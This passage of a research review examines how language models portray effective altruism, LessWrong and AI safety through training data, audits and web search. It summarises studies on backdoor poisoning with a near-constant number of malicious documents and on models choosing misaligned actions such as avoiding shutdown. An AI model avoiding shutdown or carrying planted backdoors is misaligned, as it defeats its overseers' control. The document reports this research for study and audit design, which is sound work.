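An implanted belief also may not change behaviour in every way one would expect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. This was meant to stop the model from misbehaving more generally after it learned to reward-hack, but it didn't work. A model could likewise pick up an unfavourable description of effective altruists without treating them worse in its other work, though nobody has tested this.

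In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needed about the same number of malicious documents to plant a backdoor whatever the size of the dataset. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They tested models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The result doesn't show that a few pages can set a model's general opinion. If the trigger is a string that ordinary text never uses, no other document trains the model to respond to it differently. "LessWrong" appears on many thousands of pages that describe it in different ways, and a few hostile pages would have to outweigh them.

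### What models learn from writing about AI

The experiment closest to these movements is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether training on stories, articles and research papers about AI that deceives people or seeks power makes models more likely to act that way. AI safety researchers wrote some of this text, so their warnings might contribute to the behaviour they fear.

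The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One received ordinary web text. A second received the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. A third received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations. The fourth received a similar mix, but the AI systems in its synthetic documents behaved well. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered some of these scenarios but not others.

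| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding favourable text had a much greater effect than removing unfavourable text. If the same were true of movements, a developer worried about hostile descriptions of effective altruism might achieve more by adding good neutral accounts than by deleting RationalWiki. The comparison is loose, however, because each scenario had about 2,800 documents of each kind written for it, and no movement has anything like that many for every question a user might ask. The rise in misaligned choices from 45% to 51% may also overstate the harmful effect. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the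 time, so the rise could partly reflect less consistent choices. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

### Does post-training remove the slant?

Post-training could remove a slant permanently or replace it with another. It could also hide the slant, so that ordinary answers sound neutral but the slant returns under pressure or in response to an unusual prompt.

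The evidence suggests that post-training does not reliably remove a slant completely. Waight and colleagues measured an effect of scripted news after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models identical post-training with more than two million example conversations. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Both studies used general post-training that did not target the slant in question. Commercial developers train their assistants to be balanced about parties and elections, but probably include few examples about LessWrong. A slant on a small subject may therefore survive because post-training never addresses it.

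Post-training can also change which model is more misaligned. Before post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made the most misaligned choices, but afterwards it made fewer than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Ranking the two finished models by their training text alone would have put them in the wrong order, which is a strong reason not to assume that a slanted corpus produces a slanted assistant.

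Evidence for hiding comes mostly from instructions in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that telling a model to treat a false claim as true changed its answers, but the model often gave the claim up when challenged, and its internal activity still resembled its response to false statements. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training a model to accept claims stated in its prompt. This worked better than an instruction alone, but the model still gave up those claims more easily when challenged than claims it had learned from documents. A developer's instruction to describe movements neutrally might have the same weakness. To find out, a tester would have to argue with the model or ask it to write in different genres.

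### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have trained matched models with and without the hostile or friendly pages about one of these movements. Tice and colleagues' study provides a template. For LessWrong, the versions might be these:

| Version | Training text | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | The baseline |
| 2 | No hostile pages | The effect of critics |
| 3 | No friendly pages | The effect of insiders |
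| 4 | Neither | What the model picks up from everything else |
| 5 | Hostile pages rewritten neutrally, with the same facts | The effect of wording alone |
| 6 | Everything except as many pages about some unrelated community | How much answers vary by chance |

The researchers would replace any text they removed with other text from the corpus, so that every model trained on the same amount. They would ask each model many times, in varied wording, what LessWrong is. Readers who did not know which model had written an answer would record how the answer characterized LessWrong and judge whether it was accurate. The researchers would run this test before and after giving every model the same post-training. If versions 1 and 2 differed no more than versions 1 and 6, the hostile pages would have had no detectable effect. If version 5 resembled version 2, the effect would have come mostly from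 the wording, and if it resembled version 1, mostly from the facts.

Deciding what to remove would be the hardest part. Deleting RationalWiki's article would still leave the newspaper stories, forum arguments and mirrors that repeat its claims, so the researchers would need to find paraphrases as well as copies. They would also need a rule for LessWrong posts that criticize LessWrong.

Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Six versions would take about 120,000 hours, and repeating each one to measure chance variation would multiply that. Starting from one finished base model and adding the pages in a final billion tokens of training would take only about 36 hours per version at the same rate. But because the base model would already have trained on the original pages, this design could test only the effect of adding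 pages, and it would exaggerate that effect by putting them last. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) explores a related shortcut, which transfers what a model learned in extra pretraining to a version that has already been post-trained.

Small models may also know too little for the test to work. Tice and colleagues' models answered only about one in ten questions correctly on PopQA, a test of factual recall. A model like that might describe LessWrong mostly by guessing from its name, in which case removing a few pages from its training data would change little. A larger model would give a fairer test but cost much more.

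A rough version of the experiment is possible now. Tice and colleagues released their models, and the filter that removed discussion of AI from one model's training data probably also removed most descriptions of the AI safety movement, both hostile and friendly. Anyone with the hardware could ask that model and its unfiltered counterpart to describe the movement. Comparing their answers would show how much the description depends on text about AI, but it could not separate the influence of critics from that of insiders.

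## Audits: what models say about these movements without searching

An audit can show whether a model's answers are slanted when it doesn't search, though not where the slant came from. Hardly anyone has audited what models say about effective altruism, LessWrong or AI safety. The direct evidence is mainly an informal test of moral advice and a few encyclopedia entries that models wrote from memory. In both, the models were friendlier to the movements than people worried about hostile sources would expect.

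### The test of May 2026

*The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports how seven leading models answered two questions on May 9, 2026. Two of the models ran at more than one thinking-time setting, for a total of ten configurations. The first question was "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" The second was about the best jobs a person could take, "morally speaking", and included an instruction to pick an answer even though people disagree. The poster added that instruction because the models were usually noncommittal without it.

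The poster then scored each answer:

- 3 if it endorsed effective altruism by name as the right approach
- 2 if it endorsed the approach (roughly, doing the most good) without the name
- 1 if it only cited, with approval, a framework or organization associated with the movement, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell
- 0 otherwise

The poster also noted where the movement's usual causes came in each answer's ranking. These are the results for the money question:

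| Model and setting | Score | Global health | Animal welfare | AI risk | Other catastrophic risks | Causes listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (adaptive) | 3 | 1st | 2nd | – | 3rd | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (adaptive) | 1 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | – | 4 |
| Opus 4.6 (extended) | 2 | 1st | – | 2nd | 3rd | 5 |
| GPT 5.5 (thinking) | 2 | 1st | 2nd | – | – | 2 |
| GPT 5.5 (extended) | 2 | 1st | – | – | – | 2 |
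| GPT 5.4 (thinking) | 0 | 2nd | – | – | – | 3 |
| Gemini 3 (fast) | 0 | 1st | – | 3rd | – | 4 |
| Gemini 3 (thinking) | 0 | 1st | – | 4th | – | 4 |
| Gemini 3 (pro) | 3 | 1st | – | tied 2nd | tied 2nd | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 (fast) | 1 | 4th | – | 3rd | – | 4 |

The table for the job question has an extra column for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate.

| Model and setting | Score | Global health | Animal welfare | AI risk | Other catastrophic risks | Earning to give | Causes listed |
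|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (adaptive) | 2 | 3rd–4th | – | 2nd | 1st | 5th | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (adaptive) | 2 | 1st | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 (extended) | 1 | – | – | tied 2nd | tied 2nd | 4th | 5 |
| GPT 5.5 (thinking) | 1 | – | – | 2nd | 1st | – | 6 |
| GPT 5.5 (extended) | 2 | 3rd | 4th | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 (thinking) | 2 | – | – | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 7 |
| Gemini 3 (fast) | 3 | – | – | 6th | 7th | 4th | 7 |
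| Gemini 3 (thinking) | 3 | 3rd | – | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 13 |
| Gemini 3 (pro) | 2 | – | – | tied 1st | tied 1st | 4th | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 (fast) | 1 | 7th | – | – | – | – | 8 |

Seven of the ten answers about money and all ten answers about jobs scored at least 1. Global health came first in eight of the answers about money, and AI risk came first or second in seven of the answers about jobs. Claude's answers favored the movement's ideas no more than ChatGPT's or Gemini's did.

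The scores are noisy, however. On the money question, Gemini 3 scored 0 at two settings and 3 at the third. Each setting was tested with only one answer, so the difference could come from the setting or from random variation. The poster was also the only scorer and knew which model had written each answer.

Five days later the poster added a caveat that the results depended more on wording than expected. Readers had suggested that few people outside the movement ask which jobs are best "morally speaking". When the poster asked instead which career would help other people most, the answers leaned towards effective altruism about as much as before. But the lean was weaker when the poster's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, wrote her own version of the money question and put it to the free versions of three chatbots. Claude's answer scored 2, ChatGPT's 1 and Gemini's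 0. She changed both the wording and the models, so it is unclear which weakened the lean.

The answers may also have been personalized. The poster had used private modes, but a commenter pointed out that Claude can still read a user's custom instructions in such a mode, and the models may also have known that the poster was in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the movement is strong. Two other checks have largely answered this objection. The same commenter asked the models the money question through a service that bypasses personal settings and found the same tendency. Another reader got similar answers from Chinese models on a public comparison site, where DeepSeek V4 recommended GiveWell's Top Charities Fund.

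A more serious objection is that the questions named no particular cause, whereas people usually give because of something specific, such as an illness in the family or a disaster in the news. If effective altruists wrote a large share of the good online text about giving with no particular cause in mind, a model that offered the most common answer would sound like one of them. The commenter who raised this tried a different prompt, in which a parent back from the hospital with an injured son wonders how to help less fortunate families. Gemini's answers contained nothing resembling effective altruism. The poster replied that the money question did not require neutrality between causes, since a model could have chosen a charity connected with AI or one its owners favored. This is a fair point, but the hospital prompt still shows that the slant does not appear in all advice about helping others.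 Answers to religious givers fell somewhere in between. When one commenter asked Claude about tzedakah, the Jewish duty to give to charity, about one paragraph in six drew on the movement's ideas.

Even if the result is robust, it concerns advice, and a model can recommend a movement's charities without describing the movement favorably. For example, it might recommend malaria nets because the evidence for them is good, and still tell another user that effective altruists are a cultish clique with a fraud in their past. Neither question was about what effective altruism is. The test came closest to measuring portrayal with its top score, which only four of the 20 answers received.

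### Two entries on LessWrong

LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that language models wrote without searching, is the best public source for how they describe a movement (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026). Each model wrote an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles on the subjects it had linked to, and so on. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles this way, and DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 wrote about 120,000 each. DeepSeek reached LessWrong from an article on Roam Research, a note-taking app, and GPT-5-mini reached it from one on MIRI.

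DeepSeek's LessWrong entry and GPT-5-mini's LessWrong entry are short enough to code by hand.

| | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Clear errors | Three, all in the site's history | Two, both about organizations |
| Claims too vague or doubtful to check | Some | Many, in every section |
| Loaded terms in the model's own voice | Mostly favourable: "seminal", "rigorous", "highly analytical" | Few, such as "Ayn Rand-influenced libertarian networks" |
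| Criticisms | Insularity, deference to founders, speculation, jargon | Insularity, recruitment, standards of reasoning, methods |
| Who makes them | "Critics", including some effective altruists | Newspapers and universities, with no critic named |

DeepSeek dated Yudkowsky's essays on Overcoming Bias to the early 2000s, but the blog began in 2006. It also traced LessWrong to discussions of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which began in 2010, a year after the site opened. It described the site as rebuilt first as GreaterWrong, which is only a mirror, and later as the Alignment Forum, a separate site for technical research.

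GPT-5-mini made fewer definite mistakes, mainly because it made few specific claims. It listed MIRI and the Singularity Institute as two organizations, although the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that MIRI is the later name of the Singularity Institute. It also called effective altruism an organization. The entry is otherwise mostly a list of associations. It names 27 people, including Thomas Bayes, Elon Musk and Yuval Noah Harari, while DeepSeek's entry names six. Its criticism is also vague. One sentence refers to studies by "authors connected to Zeynep Tufekci", a sociologist, but doesn't identify the studies.

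Neither entry contains the words "cult" or "fringe", and neither mentions Roko's basilisk or neoreaction, which David Gerard spent years linking to LessWrong on two wikis. DeepSeek's opening calls LessWrong a "community blog" aimed at "refining human thought", which is close to the site's longtime slogan, "a community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". Resemblance alone can't show where a model got its wording, whether the match is with LessWrong or RationalWiki, but this one counts against the assumption that a model's definition of LessWrong must come from the site's critics.

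DeepSeek called LessWrong "a central hub" for effective altruism, which exaggerates the overlap between the two movements. This may be DeepSeek's most consequential slant, although neither side intended it. A critic of effective altruism could use the description to blame the movement for anything posted on LessWrong, and an admirer of LessWrong could use it to credit the forum with other people's charity work.

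### The same project on effective altruism

LLMpedia's entries on related subjects vary a good deal, even when the same model wrote them, most clearly in how they treat Sam Bankman-Fried. In *Effective Altruism*, GPT-5-mini listed him among donors and entrepreneurs who had engaged with the movement but did not mention FTX or his conviction. That is a serious omission from a general article about the movement, and it favours the movement. The same model's version of *Centre for Effective Altruism* includes him among the charity's key people, then refers to donor scandals "similar to those involving" him, which wrongly implies that the charity's scandal involved a different donor. DeepSeek's version of that article says the FTX scandal hurt the organization, led to intense scrutiny and caused a financial crisis.

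GPT-5-mini wrote a second entry on effective altruism by accident. Its article on Vivendi Universal Games linked to "EA", which almost certainly meant the games publisher Electronic Arts, but the resulting entry, LLMpedia's *EA*, is about the movement. It is better than the intended entry in some ways. It clearly explains the charge that quantification sidelines systemic causes and local knowledge without naming any critics, whereas the intended entry names critics and gets several wrong. The intended entry also wrongly cites George Soros and Warren Buffett as influential donors to the movement, and includes Benedict Carey, a newspaper journalist, among the scholars behind longtermism.

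DeepSeek and Llama also described Yudkowsky differently. DeepSeek's entry calls him "often controversial" but has no section on criticism. Llama's entry praises his "Intellectual Honesty" without attributing the praise to anyone, but unlike DeepSeek's, it names people who disagree with him, including Andrew Ng and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. It also states that he supports Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, although he has written an essay that uses Rand's followers as an example of how a movement that celebrates reason can turn into a cult.

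### How far a few entries can be trusted

These entries show that GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek can describe LessWrong from memory without taking up its harshest critics' vocabulary, but not how often they would do so, because each entry is a single answer to a single kind of request. The models wrote at temperature 0, a setting that makes them choose the most likely next token every time, so asking again would have produced much the same text. They also wrote in the form of an encyclopedia article, which encourages a measured tone and a section on criticism near the end. A user who asks "what's the deal with LessWrong?" might get a quite different answer.

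Omissions are particularly hard to interpret. According to a second paper on the project, Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMPEDIA* (2026), the omission of a fact is not evidence that the model lacks it. Both models may contain detailed information about the basilisk and would perhaps describe it if asked.

The project's own accuracy figures don't measure whether an entry is fair, because they cover only individual factual claims. Saeed and Razniewski had a language model check claims from a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles against Wikipedia. The model found support for 68.4% of the claims and contradictions for only 1.2%, and it could not verify 30.5%. That fits the LessWrong entry, whose main fault is vagueness.

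Another of their experiments shows that articles can differ greatly in slant but little in accuracy. They told the models to write as left-leaning, conservative or neutral editors, and counted words typical of each viewpoint. On Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 tokens than conservative ones. Of 648 comparisons between editors, 37 showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. Factual precision, the share of checkable claims that were correct, never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points between two editors on the same topic and model. An audit that only checked facts could therefore miss most of what these movements' members and critics argue about.

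### How models portray politicians

Audits of politicians are far larger, and their methods would work for movements even where their results don't apply. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages each. They used simple requests, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", so that the models would answer as they would for an ordinary user. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive.

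The researchers had tagged each figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union. A single axis, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation in ratings between combinations of model and language. Prompting in Chinese made models more positive about figures friendly to the Chinese government, and prompting in Russian made them more positive about critics of the West. Ratings also varied with the developer's region. The figures that American models prompted in English favoured most, compared with Chinese models prompted in Chinese, were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Among American models, Google's Gemini rated progressive figures more positively than xAI's Grok did, while Grok favoured figures associated with national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer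 to Grok than to Gemini.

The models tested date from late 2024, and the ranking of developers may well have changed since. But the findings on language still suggest that an audit in English alone might miss differences in how models describe effective altruism in other languages, because most writing about it, including most of the criticism, is in English. A reader of the May 2026 post tried the charity questions in French and Spanish and noticed little change, but that too tested the advice models give, not how they describe the movement.

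Buyl and colleagues had each model rate its own writing, which is the weakest part of their method. A model that presents praise of a politician as fact may well rate that praise as neutral.

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, turned this problem into a measuring instrument. They took 450 sentences from news reports, put the names of 1,319 politicians into each, and asked seven models in six languages whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person. That made almost 25 million judgments. Their example of a sentence is "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict." A consistent model should give the same answer whoever X is, so any variation must come from the name. They measured it as

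inconsistency = average over sentences of H, where H = −Σ p log p,

and p is the share of names for which the model gave each of the three labels. H is zero if every name gets the same label and highest if the labels are evenly split.

All the models were inconsistent in every language. They tended to read the same sentence as more positive when it was about politicians of the left and centre, and more negative when it was about those of the right and far right. The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and stronger in larger models. Replacing the politicians with invented people of the same gender, age and country reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. This suggests that part of it came from the models' associations with real names, and part from something more general, such as sensitivity to any change in the sentence.

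This design avoids the main difficulty with sentiment studies of Wikipedia, because the facts in the sentence stay the same whichever group it names. Researchers could easily adapt it by taking the sentence "Critics accuse X of pressuring new members to donate" and replacing X with effective altruists, Quakers or Rotary clubs. The result would show how a model reads text about a movement, which matters when someone asks it to summarize an article, but not what the model writes unprompted.

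### Opinions are not portrayals

Much of the research on political bias measures models' own opinions, but people often cite it as if it showed how models treat others. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) gave the political compass test to eight models, and all eight came out economically left-wing and socially libertarian. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice website. All the models it tested leaned left, by 9% on average for the smallest and 22% for the largest, on a scale where 100% is the position of the most left-wing party in parliament.

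Such scores are themselves shaky. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, collected 88,110 answers from 11 models by putting each of 89 statements in 30 ways. They calculated a model's lean as

lean = (R − L) / 2,

where L is the share of left-wing statements it agreed with minus the share it disagreed with, and R is the same for right-wing statements. A model that agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and 30% of right-wing ones, and disagrees with the rest, has L = 0.6 and R = −0.4, so its lean is −0.5, or clearly left. The wording of the request changed the results considerably, and the political compass exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5.

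Even if these tests measured a model's opinions better, they would not show how it portrays a movement, since an atheist can write a fair encyclopedia article about Methodism. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) tested opinion and treatment separately. It compared models' votes on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions with those of real parties. The models mostly voted like parties of the centre-left or centre. The Dutch results placed them at about 4 to 6 on a ten-point economic scale, fairly near the middle. A separate analysis of how the models responded to named parties found a clear negative bias against right-wing conservative ones. The two results leaned the same way, but the voting test alone would not have shown this.

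A model's description of effective altruism may well not match its views on the movement's priorities. The May 2026 answers suggest that many models share some of those priorities, but these models could still describe the movement's members harshly. A left-leaning score doesn't reliably predict the description either, because these movements fit the left–right scale poorly.

### Designing an adequate audit

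The main requirement for these audits, as with sentiment scores for Wikipedia, is a comparison with similar movements. Good matches would have a similar size, age and amount of press coverage and, as far as possible, a similar scandal. Microfinance is a reasonable match for effective altruism, since it also promised measurable relief of poverty, attracted celebrity support and then suffered a damaging crisis in 2010 over borrowers' debts in India. New Atheism would be a good match for the rationalists because it also grew up largely online around a few prolific writers and faced complaints about its politics and its treatment of women. For AI safety, the scientists' campaign against nuclear weapons is the obvious choice. None is a perfect match, so two or three for each movement would be safer than one. Researchers should choose them before reading any of the models' answers.

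The audit should include questions people really ask, in many wordings, such as "What is LessWrong?", "Tell me about effective altruism" and "Should I take AI safety people seriously?" It should also test the reverse of each statement, as Faulborn and colleagues do. If a model agrees both that it is fair to call LessWrong a cult and that it is unfair, this suggests a tendency to agree with any statement rather than a consistent position.

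Search has to be off, along with memory, custom instructions and anything else that reveals who is asking. The simplest way to do this is to use the developer's API, which leaves out most of what a consumer app adds. But people mostly use the apps, so part of the audit is worth running there too, from new accounts.

If a developer has released both a pretrained model and its post-trained version, the audit should cover both, since a difference between them would indicate when a slant appeared. Researchers would give the pretrained model the start of a text, such as "LessWrong is", and collect many continuations. They should give the post-trained version the same openings as well as the questions. Otherwise, they couldn't separate the effect of post-training from the effect of a different prompt.

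People should then code the answers without knowing which model or version wrote them, and with the movement's name blacked out. Coders will often guess the movement anyway, but they are less likely to know the model. They could use the categories used above for LessWrong, but should also record whether the model asserts a loaded term or attributes it to someone. They should also check each answer against a list, drawn up beforehand, of facts that a fair account of that length would include. For effective altruism, the list would include both Bankman-Fried's fraud and the money that donors have moved to effective charities. Two people should code every answer so that researchers can report how often they agree. Agreement is seldom perfect even on simpler tasks. When two of Faulborn's team judged whether answers agreed with political statements, they scored 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect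 agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose that 30% of a model's answers about effective altruism are loaded, compared with 20% of its answers about microfinance. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and n is the number of independent answers about each movement. With 100 answers each, the margin is about 12 percentage points. The true difference could then plausibly lie anywhere from −2 to 22, so the audit could not exclude the possibility that the model treats the two movements alike. With 400 answers each, the margin falls to about 6 points, and the range of 4 to 16 excludes zero. With ten answers each, the number of configurations in the May 2026 test, it would be roughly 38 points.

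Real answers are rarely independent, which makes matters worse. Forty answers to the same wording resemble one another more than answers to 40 different wordings do. If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same wording and m is the number of answers per wording, then n answers are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, 400 answers to ten wordings are worth about 82, and the margin is back to 13 points. The same 400 answers spread over 100 wordings are worth about 308, which gives a margin of 7. New wordings are therefore a much better use of money than repeated runs. Putting the same wordings to both movements also helps, because a phrase that provokes loaded answers about everything will largely cancel out.

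Three movements and their three matches, at 400 answers each, would produce 2,400 answers per model version, and two coders would have to read them all. A language model could do a first pass, but researchers would need to check that its coding doesn't have the same slant it is meant to detect.

Large audits also produce false alarms. Three movements, five models and four measures make 60 comparisons, and about three of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if every model were fair. To reduce false alarms, researchers can announce their main comparison before they collect answers, or require stronger evidence for each result, as Saeed and Razniewski did for their 648 comparisons.

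## Search-time evidence: when the answer comes from pages fetched on the spot

An assistant that searches the web can take a characterization from a page published last week, too recent to be in any training data. Nobody appears to have systematically studied how assistants describe effective altruism, LessWrong or AI safety when search is on, so most of the evidence in this section comes from studies of shopping, news, general knowledge and Russian propaganda.

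### From question to answer

An assistant asked "Is effective altruism a cult?" will often answer without searching the web. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT skipped search for most answers to logged-out users of the free version, so those answers came from what the model learned in training.

If the assistant searches, it writes its own queries. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, captured the data stream behind ChatGPT's answers. They asked two fast settings the same 80 questions, 20 times each, and in the runs they could observe, neither setting searched for the user's exact words. A slower "thinking" setting averaged nearly 12 queries per answer and restricted more than half of its later queries to a particular website. A partisan page can gain influence through its vocabulary,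 because a search for "effective altruism cult" favours pages that contain the word "cult", whether they make the charge or rebut it, over pages that describe the movement without using the word.

The search tool then returns a ranked list of pages. GPT-5.5's fast setting retrieved about 23 main candidates per answer and cited six or seven pages. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) analyzed 158,099 answers to commercial questions, mostly about American home internet. In a replay of the questions, ChatGPT cited only pages its own search had retrieved. Among pages on the same website, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited them, while measurable properties of the pages explained 2.8%. The search favoured pages close in meaning to the queries, so it could rank a short wiki section devoted to one accusation above a long forum post that answers the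 accusation in passing.

The pages a model retrieves also depend partly on chance. Of the pages GPT-5.5 retrieved for a typical question, 44.5% appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and 7.7% appeared in at least 14. Two people who ask the same question about LessWrong may therefore get answers that draw on different pages.

The assistant works from extracts, and long ones are cited more often. In Jiang and colleagues' data, about 17% of cited extracts had at least 500 characters, compared with 2% of uncited ones, though length may simply reflect the kind of site. An extract can also leave out context, such as the words "critics allege" in the sentence before it.

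When the assistant finally writes the answer, it doesn't draw equally on all the pages it cites. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), Huang, Goyal and colleagues put 11,000 real Google queries to several systems. They split a sample of the answers into single factual statements and estimated how well each cited page supported them. In Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, Wikipedia pages scored 5 percentage points above the average cited page. Pages with a negative tone scored 14 points below the average, and forums and social media 22 points below. In OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with search, tone made no significant difference. A hostile forum thread could therefore be cited in an AI Overview but contribute little to its text.

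### Why search hides the influence of training

When a model writes a hostile answer after a search, the hostility could come from the pages or from the model, and the citations don't show which. Chen and Koudas found that 46% of the brands ChatGPT named had no supporting page, so the model apparently supplied them from memory. ChatGPT also included brands it already knew in its searches. If models treat movements the same way, one trained on years of news about Sam Bankman-Fried might add "FTX" to a query about effective altruism, retrieve articles about the fraud and summarize them faithfully. The answer would seem to come entirely from the pages, even though the model's training had helped to select them. A model with no slant of its own might also repeat a hostile page because the search found little else.

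An auditor can partly separate the model's effect on an answer from that of the fetched pages by holding one of them fixed. If several models answer from the same set of pages, differences between their answers must come from the models or their instructions. Differences come from the pages when one model answers from different sets of them. Neither test can show that a model inherited a slant from its training data, because neither can identify which training documents caused it.

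Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer the same queries with and without search. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text without search and 1.5% with it. The model's weights were the same both times, so training alone can't explain the change. In an answer about a disputed movement, dropping a qualifier such as "some critics think" could matter as much as a change of tone.

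Researchers who test models through a developer's API may also miss what ordinary users see. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared search products with related models on mental-health questions. ChatGPT gave 22 citations per answer, while the OpenAI model behind the API gave 3.8 and cited nothing in half of its answers. Chen and Koudas used the API for OpenAI's models, as did Huang and colleagues, so their figures may not hold for the ChatGPT app.

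### How often assistants cite wikis and forums

Wikipedia is the most-cited site in most counts, but the figures depend heavily on the system and the questions. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) pooled citations from several AI search engines, and many of the most-cited sites concern climate or health.

| System | Who counted | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google results | Huang and colleagues | 81% of queries | 42% of queries |
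| GPT-4o-mini with search | Huang and colleagues | 49% of queries | All social sites together: 0.1% of citations |
| Google AI Overviews | Huang and colleagues | 28% of queries | 7% of queries |
| Several AI search engines | *Synthetic Sources?* | 3.6% of citations | 1.6% of citations |
| Gemini, on home internet | Chen and Koudas | – | 13% of citations |

Shares of queries and shares of citations aren't comparable. An answer with ten citations, one of them to Wikipedia, counts fully towards Wikipedia's share of queries but only a tenth towards its share of citations. AI Overviews appeared for only 58% of the queries, which lowers both of their figures.

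Language also affects which sources assistants cite. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that Reddit was the top source for Google's AI search, but that Chinese assistants rarely cited the English-language sites in the study, apart from technical ones. Users in China may therefore get descriptions of effective altruism that draw on neither the movement's own pages nor its critics'.

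None of these studies appears to report figures for RationalWiki, LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. These three are probably among the many less-cited sites. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that the 200 most-cited domains received only 32.6% of all citations.

There also seems to be no academic count of how often AI answers cite Grokipedia. The trade site Everything-PR (2026) reports a commercial count by Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, which found 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia in March 2026. If that is roughly right, few answers depend on Grokipedia yet. According to Triedman and Mantzarlis, Grokipedia itself cites sites such as Infowars dozens of times.

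### Which pages models follow

Assistants often retrieve pages that disagree. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early test of how models handle such conflicts. They collected disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and paragraphs from real websites supporting each answer. A model read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and had to choose an answer using only those texts. A paragraph's win rate was the share of opposing paragraphs it beat.

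Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered the win rate, while an opening sentence saying the text was about the question raised it substantially. Such a sentence would help any page written to match a likely question, reliable or not. But the models tested, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old. The researchers also left out the web addresses, so their finding that models ignored scholarly style doesn't show whether models also ignore a source's reputation.

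Later experiments named the sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organization. They attributed the tables to invented sources and measured

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | sources not named),

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to the first table's answer. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The size of the effect varied. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, a government label raised the probability by about 30 points against a table with no source, but by only 3 points against a social media user.

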